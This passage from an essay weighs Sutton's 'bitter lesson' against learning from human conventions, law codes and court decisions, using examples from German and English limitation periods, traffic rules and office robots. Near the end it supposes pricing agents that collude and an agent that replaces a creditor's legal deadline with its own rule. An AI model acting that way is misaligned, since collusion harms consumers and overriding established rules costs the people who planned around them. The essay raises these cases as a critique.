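| What the learner has to find out | Equally likely possibilities | Bits needed |
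|---|---|---|
| Which side of the road to use | 2 | 1 |
| Which of ten greetings to use | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ten separate two-way conventions | 1,024 | 10 |
| One two-way choice for each section of the German Civil Code | 2 multiplied by itself 2,385 times | 2,385 |
| The full wording of a code with a million characters | – | about 1,000,000 |

The fourth row uses the code's section numbers, which run to 2,385. That figure is surely too low, since most sections settle more than one thing. The last row is a rough upper figure, since much of the wording could change without changing the law. It combines an invented but plausible length for the text with Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter.

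Even a legal code of a million bits would take up only 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo and a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. But it is hard to learn those bits without reading the code. A court case shows an onlooker how a few rules applied to one set of facts. If each case gave her five new bits, she would need 200,000 cases. In practice she would need more, because most cases would repeat what she already knew.

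A learner that understands what law is for would need fewer. It could predict that a buyer can complain if the seller delivers the wrong goods, so it would learn almost nothing from reading that section. It could probably also predict that creditors have limited time to sue, because witnesses forget and debtors need to be able to throw papers away, but it couldn't predict how long. If a debt falls due in February 2026, an English creditor normally has six years, until February 2032. A German creditor normally has three years, counted from the end of the calendar year, so until the last day of 2029.

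Learning the time limit for suing over a debt by trial and error would be slow and unreliable. A creditor would have to wait several years, sue, and see whether she lost. Winning wouldn't tell her much, because in both countries the debtor has to raise the time limit as a defence, and hers may not have known about it.

Practising law takes more than reading the code. The German code requires people to perform their contracts in good faith, and lawyers learn how judges interpret that requirement from a large body of court decisions, which are also human records. Where courts have not yet settled a question, a lawyer asks colleagues how they expect a judge to rule, so a system would also need to consult living people.

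### Whether reading the rules breaks the lesson

The mistake Sutton describes in his essay is building in "how we think we think". Learning from human knowledge is different, although someone who takes the bitter lesson seriously might object to it because Sutton also wrote that agents should not "contain what we have discovered". In the 1980s, researchers in London translated much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program by hand, deciding for themselves how each clause should work as a formal rule. Their approach is much closer to what he was criticising than a system that learns from the Act and from decisions about it, because such a system can form its own representation.

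A better test is whether more computation would make the human contribution unnecessary. In vision it did, as networks that learned their own features did better than programs people had written to look for edges. In chess, programs found openings as good as the human ones. In both fields, people had been approximating something that didn't depend on human opinion. But the British drive on the left by convention, so there is no better answer to which side they drive on. More computation might show that driving on the right is safer, but a driver in Leeds should still keep left because everyone else there does.

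This also weakens Sutton's strongest argument against learning by imitation. He told Patel that a language model has no ground truth, because its training shows only what people said and nothing in it defines the right thing to say. This objection is serious in physics, where everybody can be wrong, but for a convention, what people do is very close to the ground truth. If everyone in Berlin said "Platz" to make a dog sit, that would be the right word.

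Sutton has a point about change, though. People say one thing and do another, and rules change after the model has read about them, as when Wales lowered its default speed limit. A system that treats what it has read as provisional and corrects it from experience would detect that traffic had slowed. Rogers also expects to always need fresh data because the world keeps changing, and she wants the people who supply it to get credit and some reward. She and Sutton agree more than their slogans suggest about how often a system should learn, but less about who should pay for the data.

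Choosing training data can also build in human theories. Rogers notes that developers now choose data to suit particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, with hundreds of examples now replacing each rule. Someone who selected only cases that illustrated their own theory of fairness would be building in that theory the same way. In driving, however, data reduced hand-building, since half an hour of recordings replaced most of GIGAFLOW's nine tuned rewards. This suggests that a small sample of human behaviour can fit the bitter lesson better than a long list of rewards.

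### Cooperating well and breaking local rules

A system trained mainly by experience will be good at whatever fills most of its experience, which for many systems could be interactions with other machines. For example, delivery robots in an office block might pass each other on the left, while the people there pass on the right. If nine out of ten of a robot's encounters are with other robots, and it has to use one rule for everybody, passing on the left works 90% of the time and passing on the right works 10%. The robot will keep left, and its owner may be satisfied with a 90% success rate even though the robot passes every person on the wrong side.

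Meeting living people isn't enough here, because there are too few of them. If a successful encounter is worth 1 point, people would have to make the robot lose more than 8 points in each clash before it switched sides. A robot that can tell people from robots could keep two rules, which is a much easier solution. But its designers have to notice the problem, and they can't see it in an average score. They would see it at once if they reported encounters with people separately.

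Sutton hopes for what he calls decentralised cooperation, which BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes as people or machines pursuing different goals to mutual benefit. That seems achievable among agents that learn together, but the definition doesn't specify who has to benefit. Pricing agents that collude, as the software at German petrol stations may have done, are also cooperating, and they may never experience anything that shows them it is unwelcome. An agent that knew only that cooperation is rewarded would have trouble working out why competition law treats an agreement between firms to fix prices very differently from an agreement to share a delivery van.

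Such an agent might well do better than people at designing a market or a timetable, but some seemingly arbitrary details of existing institutions are useful because people plan around them. For example, a German creditor has planned around a deadline of 31 December for her claims, so an agent that settles them by a more elegant time limit of its own can lose her the money. Some writers nevertheless expect advanced AI to sweep existing institutions away. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock the idea of AI as a universal solvent for the "dross and cruft of human institutions".
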